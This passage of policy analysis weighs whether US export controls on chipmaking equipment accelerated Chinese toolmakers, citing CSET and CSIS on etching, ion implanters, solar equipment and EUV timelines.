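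A stronger test would compare Chinese makers of restricted tools with similar makers of unrestricted ones, before and after each rule. CSET's data allow only a rough comparison, by type of tool. In 2025 Chinese companies gained ground in etching, deposition and ion implantation, where controls are extensive, and lost ground in packaging and testing, where controls are weaker. This is consistent with controls pushing fabs towards domestic suppliers. But Chinese companies also gained in packaging and testing between 2019 and 2024, and they have gained almost nothing in lithography, despite strict controls and state money.

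Judging by ion implanters, the effect can be slow even where it exists. SMIC has needed a licence for American implanters since September 2020, yet China's share of that market fell over the five years to 2024, then jumped in 2025. Applied Materials' illegal shipments relieved some of the pressure, but only until mid-2022.

CSIS also points to solar cells. The United States put no controls on the equipment for making them, and China came to dominate that industry anyway. This shows that China may learn to build machines even when it can buy them. But solar equipment is much simpler than a scanner, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened in chips.

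The evidence fits the view that controls sped up Chinese toolmakers where they already had a nearly adequate product and did much less where they were far behind. Even where controls speed up the development of domestic tools, they may still delay chipmakers' access to the technology. Suppose controls brought forward China's first commercial EUV machines from 2045 to 2038. Without controls, SMIC could have been using ASML's EUV machines since about 2019, so China would still have gone without them for about nineteen years.

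Lifting the controls would probably not slow China's toolmakers. CSIS doubts that any American policy could now persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools, because Chinese leaders would expect the controls to return. It concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including pushing China towards domestic tools, but few of the benefits.
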